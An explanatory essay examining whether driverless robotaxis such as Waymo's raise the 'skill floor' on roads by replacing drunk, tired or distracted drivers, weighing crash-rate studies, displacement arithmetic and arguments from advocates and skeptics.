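# Whether automated driving protects the public from poor human drivers

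## What it means to raise the skill floor on roads

Automated driving uses hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. One argument for it is that it would raise the skill floor, meaning the standard of the worst driving that is common on a road, as distinct from the average standard. Some people drive drunk, exhausted, distracted or angry, and they endanger everyone near them. Computers don't get drunk, tired or angry, so this behavior should become less common as computers do more of the driving.

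One night in 2025, Ditto Kasendar left a friend's birthday party and took a driverless taxi home. The next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). His six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour earlier. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that a remote assistant at Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the service, had tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911.

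A man who falls asleep that quickly should not drive. The automated taxi protected him and everyone else on his route from a drowsy driver only if he would otherwise have driven himself home. If he would have gone with a sober friend or in an ordinary cab, any change in safety depends on how well the automated taxi drives compared with the friend or the cab driver. Either way, other people on the route were exposed to any mistakes the automated taxi made.

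InsideEVs' *Is It Legal To Be Drunk In A Waymo?* explains that riding drunk in a driverless taxi is legal because drunk-driving laws exist to keep impaired people from operating a vehicle, and a passenger isn't operating one. Whether the ride makes anyone else safer depends on what the passenger would have done without the taxi.

### Poor driving, average driving and the floor

Poor driving is driving that raises crash risk well above the normal level through impairment, fatigue, distraction, aggression or lack of skill. Some of it is habitual. The transportation policy group SSTI reports in *Addressing the rise in drunk driving requires a systemic approach* (2026) that the risk of impaired driving is concentrated among men, young people, repeat traffic offenders and people injured in an earlier crash. Poor driving can also be temporary. Human crash risk is higher at night, especially at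 weekends, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note, though darkness may account for part of that. Because the same person can drive carefully on Tuesday morning and dangerously on Saturday night, "poor driver" here means anyone who is driving poorly at the time. "Skill" is also used loosely in "skill floor", since many poor drivers know how to drive.

A higher skill floor does not always mean a higher average. Two hypothetical towns each have 100 drivers who each cover 10,000 miles a year, for a total of one million miles per town. The rates are crash involvements per million miles.

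| | Even town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers | 100 drivers at a rate of 4 | 90 drivers at a rate of 2 |
| Worst drivers | No worse than the rest | 10 drivers at a rate of 22 |
| Crash involvements a year | 4 | 1.8 + 2.2 = 4 |
| Average rate | 4 | 4 |

The two towns have the same average risk per driver but differ in spread, meaning how much risk varies from driver to driver. Everyone in the even town is equally risky, while a tenth of the drivers in the mixed town are eleven times as risky as the rest and account for more than half of the involvements. Bringing those ten drivers up to the standard of their neighbors would cut the mixed town's total from 4 to 2. The even town would have to improve many more drivers to get the same reduction.

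Suppose instead that the ninety careful drivers in the mixed town improve from a rate of 2 to a rate of 1, and the other ten do not change. The average drops from 4 to 3.1, almost a quarter, but the floor does not move. A safer average is therefore weak evidence that the worst driving has become less common or less bad.

### What the car does and what the person still does

Carmakers sell many kinds of automation, and most of them leave a human in charge. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual standard for classifying them, sorts vehicle features into six levels. The examples below come mostly from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

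| Level | SAE's name | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives | A car that only warns of hazards |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with some help | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watches at all times, ready to take over | GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request | Very rare |
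| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within set conditions | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, under any conditions | None exists yet |

Partial automation (Level 2) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. An automated driving system, SAE's term for Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task. The Level 4 systems in today's robotaxis matter most to the skill-floor argument. They work within set conditions, such as certain streets and weather, with nobody supervising from the driver's seat.

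The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters greatly for a drunk person because Level 2 still requires a driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." SAE assigns the role by the system's design, not by what the person does. In the 2016 edition of the *Taxonomy*, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A drunk person who switches on partial automation is therefore still driving drunk. Partial automation also adds risks, since supervising is monotonous and, as IIHS warns, many drivers trust these systems too much.

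### Crashes per million miles

Human and automated drivers should be compared by crash rate, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car becomes safer. The usual measure is the crash involvement rate, which is the number of vehicles of a given kind involved in crashes divided by the miles that kind of vehicle drove. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 64 involvements for Waymo cars over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 900,509 involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Driverless miles are those driven with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls them "rider-only" miles, but they include many miles driven without a rider.

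Both halves of the fraction cause problems. The top half depends on what counts as a crash. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) describes the 100-Car Study, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in the cars of 241 drivers and recorded about 2 million miles of ordinary driving. They logged 15 crashes that reached the police and 67 that did not. The same driving yields 7.5 crashes per million miles if only the police-reported ones count and 41 if all of them do. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so a raw comparison would be biased in favor of human drivers. To address this, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' incident reports and kept only police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22 percent of 736 incidents qualified,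 including the doubtful ones. The test is subjective, but the comparison needs some test of this kind.

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which no national rule obliges companies to publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that mileage is available for only a few operators. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of its competitors.

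The human figure in such a comparison, called the human benchmark, covers everyone who was driving, including impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. It therefore reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. It also has to come from the places where the automated vehicles drive. Waymo (2026) found that drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so the same robotaxi fleet could look excellent or mediocre depending on which city supplied the benchmark.

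An involvement rate also counts crashes regardless of fault. In a rear-end collision, both the striking and the struck vehicle count as involved, so a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light adds one to its fleet's total.

### Whose miles, at what rate

A little bookkeeping turns these rates into a prediction. Number the drivers in a region from 1 to *n*. If driver *i* covers *m*ᵢ million miles a year at a rate of *r*ᵢ involvements per million miles, the yearly total is

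*C* = *m*₁*r*₁ + *m*₂*r*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*r*ₙ

The sum counts crash involvements, so a two-car collision adds two. A person who drives sober all week and drunk on Saturday can be counted as two drivers with different rates. If *r* is replaced with rates of fatal or injury crashes, the sum counts involvements in those crashes.

Now let automated cars take over *d*ᵢ million of driver *i*'s miles, and let their own rate be *a*. Let them also add *e* million miles that nobody drove before, such as trips that people would have made on foot, or empty running between passengers. The total then changes by

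*a* × *e* − [*d*₁(*r*₁ − *a*) + *d*₂(*r*₂ − *a*) + … + *d*ₙ(*r*ₙ − *a*)]

The part inside the brackets is the reduction in crashes from replacing human driving. Each replaced mile reduces crashes by the difference between the human's crash rate and the machine's, so replacing a mile driven by one of the mixed town's ten worst drivers prevents far more crashes than replacing a mile driven by one of the other ninety. If the machine is worse than a particular careful driver, replacing that driver increases crashes. The part outside the brackets is the increase in crashes from added miles, which is positive unless the machine never crashes.

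Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes, and 31 of them had nobody inside. An empty car exposes fewer people to injury, but the researchers caution that robotaxis could shrink or reverse this public benefit if they add traffic.

The formula uses a single rate for the automated car, although that rate surely varies by street and hour, as a human's does. It also treats the rates of the people who keep driving as fixed. Automated cars might lower those rates by avoiding a bad driver's mistakes, or raise them by braking when the driver behind does not expect it.

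### Five premises

The case for automated driving as protection from poor drivers rests on five claims:

1. Poor drivers cause a large share of the harm on the roads.
2. Automated cars crash less than the drivers they replace.
3. Automated cars add no comparable harm of their own.
4. The miles they replace are miles that poor drivers would have driven.
5. No cheaper remedy does as well.

The full conclusion, that automating the driving is the best way to protect the public from poor drivers, requires all five premises to hold fully. If one is weak, a more modest claim usually still holds.

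Drunk driving alone gives a sense of how much harm poor drivers cause. About 32 percent of US traffic deaths involve drunk drivers, according to federal figures cited in Waymo's *Neurosurgeon Who Lost Son in Drunk Driving Crash*, and the technology trade group NetChoice puts the toll at 12,429 deaths in 2023. But some of those crashes might have happened even if the driver had been sober. A Waymo study supported by Mothers Against Drunk Driving estimated that without impaired drivers, the fatal crash rate would fall by an average of 23 percent across the 50 most populous US urban areas, with a 31 percent drop in Houston and only 13 percent in Minneapolis, according to MATR's summary, *Waymo Study Shows Removing Drunk Drivers Cuts Fatal Crashes Significantly* (2026). If the worst drivers caused less of the harm than people suppose, automated cars could still save many lives by driving better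 than ordinary motorists, but the case for them would then rest on raising average skill rather than the skill floor.

Whether automated driving lowers crash rates depends on the drivers it replaces, who may be better or worse than the benchmark. Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate than the human average, but a sober driver who is watching the hazard is a more demanding standard. Waymo's researchers model such a driver as NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict." If a machine beat drunk drivers but only tied with sober ones, replacing drunk people's miles would still make roads much safer, while replacing everybody else's would help little.

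Machines can also do harm in ways that people do not. Landymore's *Police Pull Over Waymo to Check for Drunk Driving* describes how Bay Area police looking for drunk drivers stopped a Waymo that had broken a traffic rule with nobody at the wheel. A software error can recur in every vehicle running the same code, whereas a drunk driver's error is limited to that driver on that night. NetChoice replies that when a human speeds through a school zone, no software update follows. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on how quickly companies find and fix their faults. Automated driving may still protect the public overall, but any new kinds of harm have to be subtracted from the harm it prevents, and they may fall on people whom the old drivers never threatened.

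Kasendar's ride home leaves open the question of displacement, meaning which human-driven miles are replaced by automated ones. Brian Hoeflinger, the neurosurgeon in Waymo's article, lost his son to a drunk-driving crash and believes that driverless cars will save lives. But his explanation of why people drive after drinking, "We all think we're superhuman," suggests a limit, because people who believe they are fit to drive have little reason to call a taxi of any kind. If robotaxis mostly carry people who would have taken a cab or a bus, their passengers may travel more safely while the drunk drivers stay on the road.

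Some cheaper remedies do not require a car that drives itself. An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Intelligent speed assistance warns a driver who exceeds the limit, or stops the car from exceeding it. SSTI wants streets designed from the start to account for impaired drivers, because roads that work only if everyone is alert and sober suit "a world that does not exist." If these remedies turned out to work as well for less money, a government worried about drunk drivers would have no reason to wait for automated driving, though it could still be worth having for other reasons, and a city could have both.

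## The case for replacing the human driver

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, is one of the most outspoken advocates of driverless cars. He argued in The New York Times in late 2025 that they are a public health breakthrough. More than 100 Americans die on the roads every day. In a radio interview, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he said "we would have declared war" if the cause were a disease, and compared the deaths to losing a planeload of people daily.

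In eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), Slotkin, who had spent weeks on Waymo's safety data, likens the 91% reduction to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the drug works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. The analogy is generous, since Waymo's trips weren't assigned at random, as patients in a trial are, and the company supplied the data.

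Slotkin also wants better data. In May 2026, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol published Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths* with 18 other clinicians. They asked Congress and the federal road safety agency to make every operator report crash rates per mile and to require independent audits. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that, according to Slotkin, neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in an autonomous vehicle company.

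Slotkin complains that people excuse poor drivers. In the radio interview, he said that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year because they are impatient, yet people expect robots to be perfect. Someone who feels fine to drive after two drinks may fear a statistically safer machine because they feel in control when they drive. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin adds that nearly all drivers think they are above average. They therefore compare the machine with an idealized version of themselves, not with the drivers actually on the road.

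Waymo's slogan on its website is that its technology "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted." On its *Safety* page, Waymo claims that a driver who is always alert, never speeds, requires seat belts and uses the newest vehicles could eliminate most serious injuries. A taxi company with human drivers could also require seat belts and use the newest vehicles, so only constant alertness and obeying speed limits count in favor of replacing the driver.

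David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said after the institute's 2026 study that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" than people, who may drive while impaired, drowsy or inattentive. He has also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### The argument from human error

Engineers were making this case long before robotaxis carried passengers. *Google’s Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (Olivarez-Giles, 2011) describes a talk by Thrun, a Stanford roboticist who was leading the Google project that became Waymo. When Thrun was 18, his best friend died in a car accident, and he later decided to devote his life to saving a million people a year. He told the audience that almost all fatal accidents come from human error and "can therefore be prevented by machines."

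Google was more modest when it announced the project. It put road deaths worldwide at more than 1.2 million a year and hoped to cut them "perhaps by as much as half," according to Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010). Chris Urmson, who led the project after Thrun, returned to the stronger claim in Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015). He attributed 94 percent of traffic accidents to human error and said that solving the problem would prevent most road deaths and injuries.

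The 94 percent figure comes from a federal survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, and it means less than Thrun and Urmson implied. Investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, which *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) defines as the immediate reason for the final event in the causal chain. A driver who misjudges a gap in traffic makes the final error, but a computer can also misjudge a gap, so replacing the driver prevents the crash only if the computer judges that gap better.

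### How an automated car handles each kind of poor driving

Waymo (2020) breaks driving into four questions any driver has to answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do?

A Waymo car finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with a detailed three-dimensional map. Its main sensors are lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras pick up colors and signs, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of cars, cyclists, pedestrians and obstacles, and prediction software works out several paths each moving object might take. A planner then chooses the car's route, lane, speed and exact path, and the car steers and brakes to follow that plan.

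Waymo has since merged many of its specialized programs into a few large neural networks that do the same jobs. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of software that checks every proposed path against the laws of physics and the traffic laws, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Different parts of an automated driving system address different kinds of bad driving. Drunk or sleepy drivers weave because they drift, notice late and overcorrect. An automated car constantly measures its position, so it can correct a small error before it becomes a swerve. Other drivers weave through traffic deliberately to get ahead. Preventing that depends more on the car's planner than on its steering, because the planner decides when a lane change is worth making.

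An automated car protects other people from a drunk or drugged passenger without a dedicated component, because the passenger has no control over the driving. Because computers sometimes malfunction, Waymo's cars run thousands of checks a second and carry a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The software should also stop the car when conditions such as a sudden snowstorm make driving unsafe, a decision that drunk drivers make poorly.

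Automated driving also eliminates driver fatigue, because a computer does not get worse at driving toward the end of a long shift. Lidar works as well at four in the morning as at noon because it supplies its own light.

Distraction is mainly a sensing problem. A person can look in only one direction at a time, and sometimes looks at a phone instead of the road. Waymo's sensors cover all directions at once, with a range of up to 300 meters. But constant sensing does not prevent a crash if the software fails to identify an object, predict its movement or plan a response. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the system at first had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and finally failed to take the right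 evasive action.

An automated car's planning software chooses its speed. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes, says of Waymo's cars in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that "to our knowledge, they don't speed." A careful driver also slows down in fog or near a crowd of pedestrians, where the legal speed may be too fast, and software does this only if its developers have designed it to.

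The planner also controls how closely the car follows the one ahead. Suppose a human takes 1.5 seconds to react and a machine takes half a second. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 44 feet every second, so the human travels 66 feet before braking and the machine travels 22. The machine gains 44 feet of room to stop if it keeps the human's usual gap, but loses that advantage if it follows 44 feet closer. In the same talk, Thrun proposed that robotic precision would let cars drive closer together in narrower lanes, which would double or triple the capacity of highways. Waymo's cars seem to have kept more of the extra room, since Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports that IIHS found they ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

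Other aggressive driving, such as cutting people off or forcing a way through a junction, depends on the software's prediction of whether the other car will yield and the planner's decision whether to rely on that prediction. Software doesn't get angry or retaliate, so road rage disappears, but automated cars may still drive pushily because a developer can build that in for reasons unrelated to anger.

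### Faults that disappear and faults that designers must remove

Any working automated driving system can't get drunk or fall asleep, no matter who built it. But it can still speed, follow too closely or change lanes too aggressively unless its developers choose cautious settings. Waymo's (2023) wording reflects this difference: its system "doesn't get distracted or drunk, and is designed to respect speed limits."

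Researchers at IIHS have estimated how much depends on each. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the federal survey behind the 94 percent figure and sorted the driver-related causes of more than 5,000 crashes into five groups:

- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or failing to see a hazard in time
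- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed
- planning and deciding, such as speeding, tailgating or driving aggressively
- execution, such as swerving the wrong way or overcorrecting
- incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle was automated, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but took the same risks that people take. Such vehicles would avoid the 23 percent of crashes that came from sensing errors alone and the 10 percent that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds might still happen. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40 percent of crashes, so the settings that designers choose matter at least as much as the fact that a machine can't be drunk.

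The 10 percent figure is probably too low. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it left out the hours when many drunk people drive home. It also counted crashes rather than deaths, and it predates most smartphone use.

The one-third figure describes what would happen if designers copied human attitudes to risk, though news reports sometimes treat it as a forecast. Waymo's cars have already done better. In the later IIHS study, they were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for a hypothetical country with only automated cars and the second is for one company's cars in ordinary traffic. Still, a 68 percent reduction would be hard to reach through sobriety and good eyesight alone, so Waymo's design choices have probably helped.

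Caution has drawbacks, however, and companies disagree about how cautious their cars should be. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compares automated cars with human drivers at junctions that have no traffic lights. Lyft's cars entered the point of conflict at speeds similar to or lower than those of human drivers, while Waymo's entered at similar or higher speeds.

Waymo has also changed how its cars drive. In 2020 it said it had designed them to drive defensively, for example by staying out of blind spots and leaving extra room for cyclists. By late 2025 it was making them more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, called the change "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco," according to eWeek. Some assertiveness may be justified, because an overly cautious car that blocks traffic is a nuisance and may be a hazard. But the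 decision was partly commercial, and Mueller warns that riders' preferences will sometimes conflict with safety.

An automated car's caution is a setting, which is mostly good news for advocates. A city that wants its human drivers to slow down has to persuade or punish them one at a time, and many will speed up again once the police have gone. A company can slow its whole fleet with one decision, and a regulator who distrusts the company can require it to. But a company can just as easily make the whole fleet more aggressive.

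### A fleet that learns together

Central control also lets a company apply what it learns from one vehicle to its whole fleet, as Waymo does. A human driver who has a near miss may drive more carefully afterward, but nobody else learns from it.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company improves its driving software. Software called the Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and trains the driving software on them. It tests the new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. Between releases, Waymo also trains the driving software in simulation, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad.

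One example from the 2020 safety report is a left turn in Mesa, Arizona, where drivers facing a flashing yellow arrow must find a gap in oncoming traffic. Engineers rebuilt the junction in simulation and created thousands of practice runs by varying the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights. The automated cars learned from these runs to inch forward and slot in behind the oncoming traffic, whereas a teenager has to learn the same turn in real traffic.

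Driving schools can never eliminate unskilled drivers, because new beginners arrive every year. According to the clinicians' letter, crashes are the leading cause of death for Americans aged 16 to 24, though that includes passengers and pedestrians as well as young drivers. Urmson said in 2015 that his motivation was to make sure his 11-year-old son would not get a driver's license in four and a half years. That deadline passed in early 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

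An update reaches every car, but it may not fix the problem. California restricted Waymo's freeway service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. The company made changes and gradually restored service from late July. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame on November 5, and that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. Updates also make the safety record harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's technology may look different today than when it drove many of the miles in its statistics. If each version is better than the last, the record understates how safe the cars are now, but the effects of a bad update would take time to appear in it.

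### Protection for people who never ride

The clinicians' letter mentions cyclists killed by red-light runners and pedestrians killed by drunk drivers, who could have done little to protect themselves. A seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it, and advice to cross carefully does not help much against a driver who ignores the signal. If an automated car replaces the drunk driver, the pedestrian is safer without having to buy or learn anything, or even know about the change. The drunk person has to ride as a passenger but does not have to sober up.

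This benefit does not require everyone to switch. Slotkin suggested in his radio interview that early adoption might bring disproportionate gains, and gave a made-up example in which 30 percent adoption cuts deaths by 40 percent. He attributed this to "network effects" and did not include a calculation, but a simple one shows how it could happen.

Suppose automated cars replace 30 percent of traffic, chosen at random, and never crash. Single-car crashes then fall by 30 percent. Two-car crashes can happen only between two human drivers, and the chance that both cars in an encounter have human drivers is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so these crashes fall by 51 percent. If each type caused half of all deaths, deaths would fall by about 40 percent.

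The result depends on the automated cars avoiding other people's mistakes as well as their own. If they prevented only the crashes that the replaced drivers would have caused, 30 percent adoption would cut deaths by 30 percent, or by more only if those drivers were worse than average.

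## The case that safer machines need not mean safer roads

Slotkin's example, in which 30 percent adoption cuts deaths by 40 percent, works only if automated cars replace human driving without adding much traffic. David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, gives a more pessimistic example in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). If automated cars are 20 percent safer per mile than human drivers, but their comfort leads to 30 percent more driving, crashes rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

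A skeptic can accept that robotaxis crash less per mile and still deny that they protect the public from poor drivers. Skeptics dispute four inferences: that a system better than the average driver is good enough, that what is true of one careful company is true of the whole industry, that a system free of human errors is free of all errors, and that robotaxi rides reduce the miles driven by dangerous drivers.

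### What the skeptics want

Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said in 2024 that automated driving technology was "not ready for prime time", and her group asked for a slower launch, according to Streetsblog's *No Driver, Mo' Problems* (2024). In her testimony to the House of Representatives, *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles* (2022), she said automation could transform road safety, but objected that the government had no comprehensive performance standards for it. Her group was still pressing for stronger requirements in April 2026, when it published a poll it had commissioned on the subject (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 2026).

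Others mainly want better evidence. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper he was "quite confident" that automated trips would eventually be much safer than human-driven ones. But he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis, and he wanted raw data and controlled experiments. IIHS has since published an independent study, but it had to rely on incident reports written by the companies. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, wants companies to disclose how much remote workers help the cars, which she calls "human babysitting". Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry best practices. Advocates such as Slotkin and his fellow clinicians have asked for much the same evidence as these skeptics.

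A third group wants fewer cars, whether people or machines drive them. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts the IIHS findings but argues for spending on public transit instead. More data on Waymo's crashes would not change that position much. Zipper partly agrees. He wants governments to try cheaper measures, such as speed limiters and safer street design, and worries that politicians will use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to delay them.

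### From better than average to good enough

A robotaxi that crashed as often as the average human driver would be "somewhere between drunk and sober", as Goodall (2021) puts it in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. Careful drivers who switched to it would put themselves and other people on the road at more risk.

Goodall estimated how much riskier average driving is than good driving. He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over about 30 million miles. Analysts noted what the drivers were doing in 905 crashes and in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. By his calculation, people drove sober, rested, attentively and cautiously 18.7 percent of the time, but only 12.3 percent of the crashes happened during such driving. Average driving was therefore about 1.5 times as risky as good driving (0.187 ÷ 0.123), and a driver who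 always met that standard would crash about a third less often than average.

Alcohol explains little of that gap. Leaving out drunk driving lowered the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1 crashes per million miles, while leaving out distracted driving lowered it to 13.5. These rates include minor bumps, and alcohol matters far more in fatal crashes. For everyday crashes, though, the objection that the average includes distracted drivers is stronger than the objection that it includes drunk ones. Waymo's 68 percent reduction is about twice the one-third reduction that Goodall's ideal driver would achieve, although the two figures cover different kinds of crashes.

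The average for human drivers also includes old cars. A new robotaxi has stability control and automatic emergency braking, while some of the cars in the human benchmark are more than 20 years old, as Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* Suppose that automatic braking makes a car much safer and the computer driver then makes it slightly more dangerous. The car could still beat the average, and its maker could credit the computer with an improvement that came from the brakes. Koopman and the law professor William Widen call this a "risk subsidy" in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

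Koopman also imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The worst driving there might be better than the worst driving today. But the roads could become more dangerous, because most of today's drivers are older and safer than an 18-year-old, and the software would not necessarily improve as teenagers do.

These objections imply that automated cars should be compared with sober, attentive people driving similar cars on the same streets. Safe-streets writers would not accept even that standard. Streetsblog calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unlivable, and cites an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Zipper adds that Americans are several times as likely to die in a crash as people in other rich countries.

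Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). He says the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. Koopman doesn't ask for perfection either. He proposes minimum requirements, including a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven cars and an ability to avoid crashes that matches a competent commercial driver's. A car would have to meet all of them, but once it did, he sees no reason to hold it back. Crash data can't settle how demanding the requirements should be, because that is partly a question of values.

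### From one careful company to the whole industry

Koopman wrote in reply to a reader that Waymo's safety claims are overstated and "even if true do not apply to other companies." IIHS's study supports Waymo's claims, but not those of other companies. CBS News reported in February 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin may have crashed more often than human drivers in 2025. If so, an automated car isn't safe just because it can't drive drunk. IIHS notes that two earlier robotaxi programs, at Uber and at General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, shut down after notorious crashes.

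Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* praises Waymo and strongly supports the spread of automated cars, but it says no other maker has demonstrated a safety record like Waymo's. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper there was too little data on Tesla's and Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions.

Companies' own figures may not fill the gap. Kirkham (2026) reports in *US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data* that two senators asked the federal road safety agency to examine Tesla's crash statistics for the system after a Reuters investigation found that the company had exaggerated its safety claims. The dispute shows why outsiders want to check such figures, but not how safe Tesla's robotaxis are, because "Full Self-Driving" is only partial automation.

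Chase's demand for federal rules makes the most sense here. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language* objects that the country has no minimum federal safety standards for the technology. Without them, much of Waymo's caution is voluntary, and a less careful competitor can carry passengers on the same streets. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety raised a related problem at a House hearing on a bill to govern automated vehicles. Under the draft, companies would write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a vehicle is safe, but would not have to submit them routinely to regulators, according to Smart Cities Dive.

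Even Waymo's safety record may not predict how safe its cars will be in the future. Liu points out that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Updates also change how the cars drive, so Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after each major update.

That rule would be very hard to meet for deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculates that a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars have no more than one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Waymo's driverless total was 127 million miles in September 2025, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026, an increase of about 16 million miles a month.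 At that pace, each new version would need more than a year and a half without a fatal crash, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

Less serious crashes are common enough to reveal a problem sooner. At the rates IIHS found, Waymo's cars would be involved in about 20 police-reportable crashes over 16 million miles, and human drivers in about 65. If an update made the cars drive as badly as people, the change should therefore be visible in crash rates within a month or two, unless the update caused a rare but deadly fault. Crash rates for each company and major software version would answer much of this objection.

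### From no human errors to no errors

Koopman (2024) lists "Robotaxis won't make stupid driving mistakes" among the industry phrases that damage public trust. Automated cars do make mistakes that look stupid to people. Liu told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for humans. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that ran into the back half of an articulated bus because its software was tracking the front half and ignoring the rest. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people also make every type of mistake they list.

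Unlike human drivers, cars in a fleet that learns together can fail at the same time. Koopman and Widen warn that a power cut, an overloaded phone network or a faulty update could affect hundreds of cars at once. Forecasts that treat each crash as an independent event would miss this risk. Cummings has suggested that a faulty update may explain why Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Waymo did not directly address that possibility, but said it rigorously tests every major update.

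This objection is weaker against a crash rate than against a general claim that the machines are safer. Waymo's 68 percent reduction already includes the crashes its software caused, so subtracting them again would count them twice. But it leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, though none definitively hurt anyone. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department of Transportation has since called an automated vehicle that can't deal safely with first responders a danger to the public.

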